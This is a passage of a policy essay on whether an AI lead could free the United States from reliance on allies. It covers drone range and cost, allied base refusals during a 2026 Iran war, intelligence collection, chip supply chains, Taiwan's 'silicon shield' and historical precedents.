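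The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a second competition (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, so 60,000 would have lasted it six months. Parts shortages have already slowed deliveries from the winners of the first competition (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The Air Force plans to have 500 drone "wingmen" to fly alongside its fighters by 2032 (DefenseScoop 2026, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*).

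None of this shows what a country with a large AI lead could do if it tried. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn estimate that the United States spends less than 0.5% of its defence budget on cheap precise weapons (*First Ukraine, Now Iran*). The purchases do show how long the change takes. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator programme. By January 2025 the programme's future was in doubt (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone work together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An AI lead that lasted three years could easily end before the Air Force had its 500 wingmen.

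### Wars between equals

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the United States will still need large numbers of people even if it buys robots. When a war threatens a country's survival and neither side has clearly better technology, each side escalates in response to the other until only masses of soldiers can settle it. The essay reads Thucydides as saying that fear, honour and interest drive people to war, and argues that machines do not reduce these motives. Wars fought with machines may be easier to start and harder to finish.

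In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, one of several forecasts that proved wrong. Meanwhile, troop numbers fell without a matching fall in threats. The active American force of 1.28 million in 2024 was the smallest since 1940, though the yearly base budget had grown from about $480 billion in 2008 to a request for $895 billion. Britain's army has shrunk from 109,600 to 76,950 since 2000. If a long war did cause heavy troop losses, the United States and its closest allies would both be short of soldiers.

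The essay's argument depends heavily on "technological parity". A country with a decisive AI lead would not be fighting an equal, and its opponent could not force it into a war of attrition. The essay therefore gives good reason to think that a lead of months would not reduce the need for allied soldiers, but little reason to think the same of a decisive lead. Its warning about wars that are hard to finish also applies to wars against much weaker opponents. By August 2026 the United States had carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran, and a preliminary peace deal had been signed and collapsed.

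### Robots as a tripwire

American soldiers abroad also signal that Washington means to keep its promise to defend its allies. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but it served as a tripwire. In the classic account, *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that once those soldiers had died, no president could have stayed out of the war.

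Dan Reiter and Paul Poast later argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces do not reliably deter. An attacker may doubt that a few deaths would bring in the protector's main army, or may expect to seize what it wants before that army arrives. In their view, a force must be large enough to affect the local fighting. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 even though about 500 American military advisers were there. This is fairly weak evidence for their view, because the withdrawal of American combat troops the year before probably mattered more to Pyongyang than the advisers who stayed.

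The Iran war is not a clean test either, because the United States attacked first. About 40,000 American troops at almost 20 sites did not stop Iran from firing at the bases and the countries around them. Many people in the Gulf now ask whether the bases protected them or made them targets, a question Gause (2026) discusses in *American Bases in the Gulf*.

Robots would make a poor tripwire in Schelling's sense, because people do not mourn them. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *WORLD: Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran shot down about a dozen Reaper drones in the first weeks of the 2026 war. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) lists a lower risk of escalation among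 the effects of uncrewed aircraft. A lower risk helps anyone trying to avoid a war, but a tripwire works only if its loss causes escalation.

If Reiter and Poast are right, though, this matters much less. Several thousand armed robots that could slow an invasion would deter better than a few hundred soldiers who would die without slowing it. Washington could also program the robots to fire back without waiting for orders, so that an attacker could not hope that a president would hesitate. But then a border skirmish could entrap Washington and the host in a war that neither wanted.

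A government unsure which theory is right can hedge cheaply by stationing many robots and some soldiers abroad. It could then bring most of its troops home, but the host country would still have to agree to both the robots and the remaining soldiers.

### How far a cheap drone can fly

Whether machines reduce the need for nearby bases depends mainly on range. The American one-way attack drone LUCAS can fly about 500 miles and costs between $10,000 and $55,000. According to The Maritime Executive's *Study*, Guam, the American territory closest to Taiwan, is more than 1,700 miles from the island, while northern Luzon, in the Philippines, is about 400 miles away. Chinese forces have only about 110 miles to cross.

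| Weapon | Range in miles | From northern Luzon (400 miles) | From Guam (over 1,700 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATACMS ground-launched missile | 180 | Falls short | Falls short |
| LUCAS drone | 500 | Reaches Taiwan | Falls short |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Up to about 1,000 | Reaches Taiwan | Falls short |
| Shahed-136 drone | Up to about 1,240 | Reaches Taiwan | Falls short |

Better software would not move any of these weapons into the last column, because their range depends on fuel and engines. If the United States relied on cheap drones to defend Taiwan, it would need access to Luzon, Japan's southern islands or Taiwan itself more than it does now.

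The drones' low speed is another reason to base them nearby. The maker of LUCAS lists a cruising speed of 55 knots for a nearly identical target drone, at which the flight from Luzon takes more than six hours. An invasion fleet moving at 15 knots would need about the same time to cross the strait, so drones launched when the fleet set out would arrive as it landed. CNAS recommended in 2024 that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before any war, because moving them there during one would be dangerous and would use up scarce transport aircraft. It also warned that storing them there could provoke China.

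Cheap drones also carry little. LUCAS has a payload of about 40 pounds, according to MyBaseGuide, while a Tomahawk carries a 1,000-pound warhead. Matching that weight takes 25 drones, which cost $875,000 at the $35,000 apiece that an American spokesman gave TWZ, while a Tomahawk costs more than $2 million. But Horowitz and Kahn note that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80% of such drones. At that rate, 125 drones costing $4.4 million have to take off for 25 to arrive, and 25 small explosions would still not break a bunker. Against a radar, which one small warhead can wreck, the drone is much cheaper, since five of them at a total of $175,000 should produce one hit.

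A country with an AI lead could get around this by making long-range weapons cheap as well. If the cost of military hardware fell by 90%, as the Foundation for American Innovation forecasts, a Tomahawk would cost about as much as six LUCAS drones. A submarine could then fire large numbers of Tomahawks from 1,000 miles away without asking anyone's permission. Cheap manufacturing would therefore do much more than smarter drones to free the United States from allied bases.

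Launching drones from ships already reduces the need for allied bases somewhat. The Navy launched a LUCAS attack drone from the USS Santa Barbara in late 2025 (NAVCENT, *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*). But a ship using them has to sail within 500 miles of its target, where enemy missiles can reach it, and then return to port for more drones. Kelly Grieco and Maximillian Bremer's *Fighting China, Fast and Slow* proposes autonomous cargo drones to keep forces supplied when an enemy is bombing ports and airfields. These would reduce the need for a large harbour, but they would still need somewhere to land.

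A plan that CNAS published in 2026 would make Taiwan responsible for most of its early defence. The island would mass-produce drones, mines and short-range weapons and use them in a layered defence against an invasion, because outside help might come late, Taipei Times (2026) reports. These weapons would replace American forces in the first days, and American success would depend on how well Taiwan prepares.

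### What the refusals of 2026 cost

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested how much it matters when allies refuse access. By the end of March, several allies had refused or limited the use of their bases or airspace for the war. Reacting to Spain's restrictions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said at the time that NATO is useful to the United States because it lets Washington station troops, aircraft and weapons around the world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

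Britain at first refused to let the United States use Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, and RAF Fairford in England. On 1 March, after Iran had retaliated against its neighbours, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed their use for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles at their source. On 20 March his government extended this to strikes on sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can keep defensive and offensive flights apart during a war.

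Throughout March, Spain denied the United States use of its bases at Rota and Morón and rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling aircraft, The Aviationist (2026) reports. The United States moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of the country. It had reportedly considered basing bombers at Morón, from which they could have flown straight down the Mediterranean. France, Greece, Italy, Austria and Switzerland also restricted overflights, according to Dumbacher.

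This mattered because of distance. According to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role*, Iran is about 2,300 miles from Diego Garcia, 2,500 from Fairford and 6,500 from the B-2 bombers' home base in Missouri. When B-2s attacked Iranian nuclear sites from Missouri in June 2025, the round trip took about 37 hours. At the same average speed, a round trip from Fairford would take about 14 hours. If crews needed ten hours between flights, a bomber at Fairford could fly about twice as often as one in Missouri.

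The United States bore that burden only briefly. Four B-2s flew from home on the first day, and within a couple of weeks 12 B-1s and six B-52s had landed at Fairford. Losing access to Spain added many hours to bomber flights. Some went around over the Atlantic and through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law protects passage, and others crossed France despite its reported restrictions. The Air Force and Space Force had still carried out more than 10,000 combat flights by 23 March. *The Access Issue*, an older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that refused access had never stopped a major American operation, and it did not stop the Iran war either.

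But this was because other allies said yes. Fairford replaced Morón, the Portuguese airfield in the Azores stayed open to aircraft in transit, and fighters flew from Jordan and Israel. About 75 refuelling aircraft in the region supported close to 300 fighters and the bombers. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense (2026) that tankers were the most likely limit on the campaign if fighters had to fly from farther away. An uncrewed bomber would avoid crew fatigue on a 37-hour flight, but it would burn as much fuel, and its tankers would still need bases. The refusals did little harm because the United States had other hosts, which is a reason to have many allies.

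The bases that hosts did make available were expensive to repair and defend. Iranian attacks damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American sites, according to a Washington Post analysis in the Daily Herald's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*. The American Enterprise Institute estimated in April that repairs would cost $5 billion. Commanders moved most of the people out of range at the start. Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, an army headquarters, is 62 miles from Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. American forces also used more than 1,000 advanced interceptors to protect their own people in the region, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports in *Pentagon weighing smaller U.S. military presence in Gulf once Iran war ends* (2026). At $4 million or more each, the interceptors cost at least another $4 billion.

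By late July the United States had used roughly 1,800 Patriot interceptors, about 65% of its stock, and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to a CSIS estimate in Army Times (2026). Manufacturers were delivering about 600 a year, so replacing the used interceptors would take about three years at that rate.

The Pentagon is therefore considering moving troops west, away from the Persian Gulf. Troops farther west would still be at risk, since an Iranian attack killed four Americans in Jordan in July. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) recommends spreading out and hardening the bases and buying more submarines and expendable drones, which can work from more kinds of bases and ships.

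The war and the range figures together suggest that machines will change which bases the United States wants. Launch sites near an enemy become more useful if nobody has to live on them, while crews, tankers and repair shops belong in places like Fairford and the Azores. With enough launch sites, Washington would have Krepinevich's layering and no single host would have a veto, though quite a few hosts would still have to agree.

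Uncrewed weapons also create a new dependence on private companies. Severini reports that the Pentagon and SpaceX haggled during the war over the price of the satellite connection that guided American drones, and that the cost of each drone doubled. Washington may find SpaceX easier to deal with than Spain, but unlike Spain, SpaceX is not bound to the United States by a treaty.

### Reading intelligence and collecting it

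Intelligence agencies collect information, for example by intercepting radio messages, and then interpret it. AI makes interpreting it much cheaper. Software can translate, transcribe and sort far more material than any staff can read, and it can search drone video that analysts used to watch themselves. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a $70 million contract for software to analyse such video and has grown into a $1.5 billion programme. According to Severini, the American military used it in the war against Iran, with help from Anthropic's models. If allies contributed only linguists and analysts, the United States could probably soon do without most of them.

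Collecting intelligence depends on where the equipment is. Pine Gap, a base that Australia and the United States run together near Alice Springs, receives signals from American spy satellites positioned over Asia and the Indian Ocean. A station in Missouri could not receive those signals because the satellites are below the horizon there. A station on Guam could receive signals from most of them, but it would be within reach of Chinese missiles and of ships that might intercept the signals. The risk of interception is one reason the Americans chose the central Australian desert in the 1960s.

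Radar faces the same limit. A radar 1,000 km from a launch site first sees a rising missile at a height of about 80 km, if one ignores the slight bending of the beam. A radar 3,000 km away sees it only at nearly 800 km, and many missiles never climb that high. Below those heights the radar receives no signal from the missile, so better analysis cannot help. Japan is about 1,000 km from North Korea's launch sites, and Guam is more than 3,000 km away.

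According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, Britain's signals agency tapped the fibre-optic cables that come ashore there and shared what it found with the Americans. Agencies used to collect much more than their analysts could use. AI lets them use more of it, so a good tapping point may be worth more to Washington than before.

Allies can also stop sharing intelligence. In 2026 British and Canadian intelligence officers held back some information or attached conditions to its use, citing what Dumbacher calls the illegal American targeting of civilians in the Caribbean. She expects American officials to lose confidence in their own assessments just when AI makes false information easier to produce and they need more sources to detect it.

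An ally's independent source is hard to replace with more analysis. Suppose an agency thinks a report is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time confirms it. The agency should now be 80% confident. If an ally's equally reliable and independent source also confirms it, the agency's confidence should rise to 94%. A hundred AI analysts rereading the first source's message would leave it at 80%, unless the first reading had been a mistake.

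AI may eventually get around some of these limits. Satellites can pass data to each other by laser until one of them is over American soil, and cheap automated manufacturing could make it possible to launch enough of them to reduce the need for Pine Gap. Hacking also depends little on location. A model in Maryland that can break into a foreign ministry's network doesn't need access to a cable in Cornwall, and the best American models already complete most steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Of the three military contributions compared here, an AI lead could probably replace intelligence soonest, because much of the substitute is software. But targets that keep their secrets off the network, as careful governments do, would still have to be watched from nearby.

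### Allies that cannot keep up

AI can also make an ally less useful without replacing anything it does. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expected armies to divide into those with military AI and those without. The United States flew most of the missions over Yugoslavia in 1999 partly because many NATO members had few precision-guided bombs and too little training to use them. AI could widen that gap and lead the better-equipped side to complain that the others contribute too little.

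He also pointed out that software for recognising missile sites must learn from large amounts of data, and allies are reluctant to share secret data. AI speeds up fighting, which leaves governments less time to agree on what to do. Voters may object too. In a survey he cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed autonomous lethal weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Either government might let American troops stay but forbid them to use such weapons from its territory, so the weapons could not replace the troops there.

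Opinion may have changed since the war in Ukraine made armed drones common, and practice has changed too. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven from the American company Palantir, which lets allied staffs work with the same kind of software as the Americans. The purchase narrows the gap that worried Lin-Greenberg, but it also makes it harder for an allied headquarters to fight without an American supplier. The United States therefore gets more useful partners who are less able to act without it.

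## Could AI make American industry self-sufficient?

Cheap long-range missiles would let the United States do without some allied bases, but American industry would have to build the missiles, and it relies on allies for many of its parts, materials and machines. It relies on them most for the chips that AI runs on, so a government that hoped to use an AI lead to replace allied industry would depend on that industry for the lead.

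### The making of one chip

Nvidia designs its Rubin AI chip in California, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes it with a "3 nm" process. The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer generation.

TSMC prints the finest layers of the circuit with extreme ultraviolet light. According to Chatham House, only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that can do this. ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from German firms, and its subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, which gives Washington a say in where ASML sells.

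Japanese companies dominate several less famous steps in chipmaking. Before printing starts, a machine coats the silicon wafer with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist. Industry estimates usually give Japanese firms about 90% of the market for the most advanced photoresist, and Tokyo Electron about the same share of the coating machines. The food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film that goes underneath high-end processors.

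The United States is strong in other chipmaking tools. When TSMC equipped its first American plant, it named six long-time suppliers. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), two are Dutch and one is Japanese.

TSMC is the largest foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It earned about 70% of foundry revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips was even higher.

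Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung raised its share of HBM revenue to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives rounded shares of 50% for SK hynix and 18% for the American company Micron. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Nvidia can make Samsung and SK hynix compete for its orders, but both are South Korean and together they hold more than four-fifths of the market. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

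Finally, TSMC joins the processor and the memory in a single package, mostly in Taiwan too. Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) that the company is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging sites.

### The Arizona plants

TSMC (2022) planned to make 4 nm chips in Arizona from 2024 and 3 nm chips from 2026, for about $40 billion in total. The first plant has been making 4 nm chips since late 2024, and about the same proportion of them work as in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. After five years of construction in Arizona, the plant was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It is now supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips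 in a year* (2026).

TSMC delayed the start of production at its second Arizona plant from 2026 to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports. That was still the target when TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

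| Arizona plant | Progress | First chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | In production | Late 2024 (4 nm) |
| Second | Tools due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 (3 nm) |
| Third | Ground broken April 2025, tools due September 2027 | About mid-2028 (estimate) |
| Fourth and fifth | Site work began in 2026 | About 2030 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that later plants are built as quickly as earlier ones. The third plant broke ground in April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*, and will get its first tools about 29 months later. The second plant will need roughly ten months to go from tools to chips. If the third plant takes as long, it will produce chips about 39 months after breaking ground.

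TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion in July 2026. The money is for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). When the plan was for six plants, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected Arizona to eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips. The share could now be larger. Intel, the only American company that makes chips near this level, began making chips in volume with its newest process in Arizona in late 2025, at first mostly for its own processors.

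By about 2030, the United States could probably make a large part of the advanced processors it needs. But the plants will still use Dutch and Japanese machines, and the processors will still need memory that mostly comes from South Korea. Each new plant in Arizona reduces American dependence on Taiwan but increases dependence on the Netherlands, because it adds to demand for ASML's machines.

### What AI could speed up

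AI could help first with design, because designers can test ideas in simulation. American engineers might get more computing out of older kinds of chip, or find another way to print circuits. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2025 that it was developing an X-ray printing machine that it hopes will rival ASML's.

Turning such a design into a reliable machine takes much longer. ASML needed roughly two decades to get from early research on extreme ultraviolet light to volume production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped China build a prototype in Shenzhen, which generated the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for one in 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

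China hired those engineers because they learned much of what they know on the job and never wrote it down. An AI trained on published papers would lack that knowledge. It could learn some of it from data from machines in use, but ASML and TSMC own most of that data. With better AI, American engineers would probably beat the Chinese timetable, and might beat it easily if ASML helped them.

Robots would change chip plants less than one might expect, since machines already carry the wafers. They could do more on the building site. If robots and better planning made construction ten times faster but didn't shorten the ten months between the first tools and the first chips, construction would take about three months instead of 29. The whole project would take 13 months instead of 39, which is three times as fast.

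Those last ten months are hard to shorten because each wafer spends three months or more in the plant. Engineers who change an early step wait weeks or months to see the full effect. Good simulations could reduce the number of trials, and plants already run many wafers in parallel, but some waiting would remain. The machines also take time to build, and ASML makes only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year.

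An American programme to replace allied factories with robots would have to begin by buying a lot of equipment from allies, unless it bought from China. Nabtesco, a Japanese company, puts its share of the precision gears for the joints of medium and large industrial robots at about 60%. Many machine tools, which cut metal parts for other machines, also come from Japan and Germany. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures that Brookings cites.

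AI Scenarios forecasts that a superpower could build its own chip supply chain within a few years. That looks about right for making processors, which may not need much AI because TSMC is moving its methods and engineers to Arizona. The forecast looks optimistic for making lithography machines, unless the AI is far better than today's or ASML agrees to move production to the United States.

### Ships, explosives and ore

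The United States is much further behind in shipbuilding. It builds about 0.1% of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while China builds more than half and South Korea and Japan most of the rest. AI could plan the work, and robots could do more of the welding, but a shipyard also needs dry docks and hundreds of suppliers. As with chips, the quickest remedy has been to bring in foreign companies. Hanwha, a South Korean group, bought a shipyard in Philadelphia in 2024.

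Knowing how to make an explosive is of little use without a plant to produce it. Chemists first made TNT in 1863, but the United States stopped producing it in 1986 and has since bought much of its supply from Poland. In 2024 the US Army ordered a new plant in Kentucky, due in 2028. The plant requires no discoveries from AI, but it will still take about four years to build.

America depends mainly on China for critical minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets. Allies, above all Australia, are an alternative source. AI might remove the need for some minerals by finding substitutes, and Niron Magnetics, a company in Minnesota, already makes magnets from iron and nitrogen instead of rare earths. Better prospecting helps less with self-sufficiency, because the ore it finds may be abroad. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses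 AI to search for ore, has its best-known project in Zambia.

S&P Global calculated in 2024 that a new American mine takes about 29 years on average to get from discovery to production. Much of that time is spent on permits, lawsuits and raising money. The government could shorten this by changing the law, with or without AI.

### Pax Silica

While the Commerce Department draws factories to Arizona, the State Department is organising the countries that own the rest of the supply chain. Its Pax Silica initiative aims to make the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing for AI more secure. The initiative's founding declaration had seven signatories at first and 25 by August 2026 (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*).

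Japan and South Korea contribute machines, materials and memory chips. The Gulf states provide money and energy, and Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan supply minerals. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the two most important chokepoints, took part in the launch but were not among the seven signatories.

The signatories of Pax Silica promise very little. According to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, they "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to cooperate on investment security and "seek" to use only trusted networks. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, but this does not guarantee access to American models. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists the usual criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and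 that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The San Francisco declaration of November 2026 went a little further by proposing five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

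Like the German Marshall Fund, the newsletter International Intrigue describes Pax Silica as an acknowledgement that the United States does better against China with partners. That seems right for now, since an administration with little sentimental attachment to allies would probably seek partners only if they were useful. But American officials describe partners as "aligned" more often than as allied, and nothing in the declaration would stop the United States from replacing a partner's contribution once it could.

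### Leverage with an expiry date

Forethought proposes a trade of chips for model access, in which allies would buy frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies and their armed forces would get comparable access. The Arizona plants give allies another reason to make that trade early. Anton Leicht also advises allies to hold on to their chokepoints, but he concedes that the United States has an incentive to rebuild them at home and cut the allies out.

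A rough calculation shows how quickly the threat to stop selling chips would weaken. If allies cut off all new chips for a year, the damage would depend on how fast American computing capacity would otherwise have grown and on what share of the new chips American plants make. The table covers two cases, one in which the whole country's capacity doubles every seven months, as the largest American site's has, and one in which it grows by 20% a year.

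| Growth of computing capacity | All new chips from allies | Half of new chips made at home |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 30% | 65% |
| 20% a year | 83% | 92% |

Each figure is American capacity at the end of the year under the embargo, as a share of what it would have been otherwise. In the middle of a race, the embargo would eliminate most of the capacity the United States expected to have. Once growth slowed, the same embargo would reduce capacity only slightly, even if every chip came from abroad. Allied leverage could therefore fade before American plants are finished, because the United States would already have enough chips.

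The loss from an embargo on ASML's machines would build up over years, because the machines already in Arizona would keep running as long as spare parts lasted and somebody could service them. The Dutch threat is therefore weaker in a crisis but longer-lived, since American chip plants will also need new machines in the 2030s. South Korea is somewhere in between, because Micron could expand, but only over several years.

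Forethought thinks allies must also be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses them access, and in the extreme case to sell China their chips and chipmaking equipment. This threat might remain effective after American plants open, more so than the embargo. Even if the United States no longer needed ASML's machines, it would want to keep China from getting them until China could make its own or had fallen too far behind to matter.

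A threat by allies to help China may not be credible. Taiwan could hardly arm the country that claims it, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection. Washington could also retaliate by withholding Nvidia's chips, as Brookings warns. A threat to switch to Chinese models is more credible. Allies can already download ones that are a few months behind the frontier without offering Beijing anything, so losing access to American models would hurt them less than Forethought implies. It would hurt most in cyber defence, where the Chinese models are further behind.

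Forethought's last demand is for superintelligence that refuses to crush the allies. If such a system were already in place, American plants would not undermine it, but the allies would need to win that concession while they still had something to withhold. They could seek a more modest version now. Forethought suggests that they press for transparency about how Washington's most powerful AI systems should behave, and for military AI that obeys international law.

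Leicht prefers deals with companies. A country that builds data centres for an American AI company in return for access gains a partner that will lobby Washington for it. The data centres stay on allied soil after the Arizona plants open, but they become less important as American capacity grows. If that capacity doubles every seven months, a site equal to a tenth of it today will equal about 1% of it in two years unless the host keeps enlarging the site.

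Chatham House and Brookings both recommend specialising, though for different purposes. Chatham House wants middle powers to become indispensable in one or two parts of the AI supply chain, trade that position for long-term access to models, and block foreign takeovers of companies that might become the next ASML. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, for more than $500 million as a warning. It admits that nobody knows which companies will be the chokepoints of the 2030s.

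Allies that rely on an industrial speciality need to stay ahead in it. The United States could eventually copy a speciality that stayed the same, and AI would make copying cheaper. A company that improves its machines every year would be harder to copy, because the copy would be out of date by the time it was finished. Leicht similarly argues that if Europeans and East Asians make their factories flexible enough to work closely with frontier models, American companies will have less reason to rebuild them at home.

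Brookings (September 2026) recommends that middle powers focus on AI for physical industry, such as robots, power grids, hospitals and railways. They can't beat China on price there, so it suggests concentrating on systems that governments would not trust a Chinese supplier to run. European public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, and Brookings wants governments to commit a share of such spending in advance to give companies a reason to invest. Noetra, a Japanese consortium, plans a model for robots around 2030.

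American chip plants would affect this proposal the least, because its customers are the allies' own hospitals and railways. For the same reason, it would do little to make the United States need those allies. Brookings acknowledges this, since it does not want middle powers to use their industrial positions to apply pressure. Its plan would leave them with less to lose if Washington lost interest, which in Snyder's terms also improves their balance of dependence. But even Noetra intends to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

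### Would Taiwan lose its shield?

If losing an industrial monopoly weakens a country's protection, the effect should be visible in Taiwan, which has the most valuable one. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits Washington to provide defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but not to fight. Many Taiwanese therefore see the chipmaker TSMC as a "silicon shield", because they believe the United States could not let China take or destroy it.

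On this view, every chip plant in Arizona makes Taiwan less safe. If American companies could get most of their chips at home, a president would lose one strong reason to risk a war with China. Taiwan's government seems to share some of this worry. Its officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's plants abroad should stay two generations behind those at home, and its negotiators refused an American proposal to split production evenly between the two countries.

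Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued the opposite when he made that proposal in September 2025. If Taiwan made 95% of the chips, he asked, how would the United States get the ones it needed to defend the island? If China could stop the American economy by blockading Taiwan, it might also deter Washington from helping. With plants in Arizona, the United States could keep fighting for longer. Lutnick had a motive to say this because he wanted the factories, but the argument does not depend on it.

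The two sides disagree about what TSMC's monopoly gives Washington a reason to do. TSMC's plants need constant supplies of foreign parts and materials, so they would probably not survive a war in working order. The monopoly is therefore more a reason to prevent a war than to win one. Washington could prevent a war by deterring China, and that would protect Taiwan, but it could also do so by pressing Taipei to give Beijing some of what it wants.

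History suggests that chips are not the main reason for American protection. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and ended it when it recognised Beijing. It sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island during the crisis of 1996, when TSMC was still a fairly small company. In January 1950 President Truman said he would give Taiwan's government no military aid, but in June, after North Korea invaded the South, he sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait. Washington had become more afraid of communist expansion, and of what an enemy could do from an island between Japan and the Philippines, though Taiwan itself had become no more useful.

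That reason would remain if Taiwan lost its monopoly, but not if a decisive AI lead left China unable to threaten anyone. The monopoly has not made America very grateful to Taiwan either. In 2024 Donald Trump complained that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and said it should pay for its defence. Taiwan's latest promises of factories came with a trade agreement, announced in January 2026, that offered lower tariffs but no new promise of defence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's extra $100 billion as a result of that deal.

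Moving chip production to Arizona probably weakens Taiwan's protection somewhat, because it removes one American reason to defend the island, though older reasons remain. The move is also slow. When TSMC's second Arizona plant starts making 3 nm chips in late 2027, the company will have been making 2 nm chips in Taiwan for about two years. Taiwan keeps a head start as long as the companies competing for the AI lead want the newest chips, but it has to renew that head start with every generation.

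## What happened when earlier technologies reduced dependence on allies

The United States protected Taiwan long before Taiwan had chips to sell, so it might continue to do so once it can make its own chips. Earlier changes had already reduced its need for other partners. In the 1960s, American nuclear bombers stopped needing most of their bases in Europe and North Africa. Guided bombs later let American pilots do alone what had once also required allied squadrons, and shale drilling replaced most of the oil that the country bought from the Persian Gulf. In 1991, the Soviet Union, NATO's main enemy, broke up.

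### Bombers that could fly from home

The atomic bomb gave the United States a very large military lead, but at first it made foreign bases more valuable because most American bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from home. In November 1946, six B-29s visited European capitals, flew along the border of the Soviet zone and surveyed airfields they might use, according to *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1981* (Hopkins, 1982), the official history of the command that ran America's nuclear bombers. The United States signed the NATO treaty in April 1949, four months before the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly.

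The need for bases grew in the 1950s because most of Strategic Air Command's bombers were B-47s, medium-range aircraft that had to start near their targets or refuel on the way. From 1957 the command kept armed B-47s on alert in England, Spain and Morocco. By mid-1958 it had six at each base, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Reflex*.

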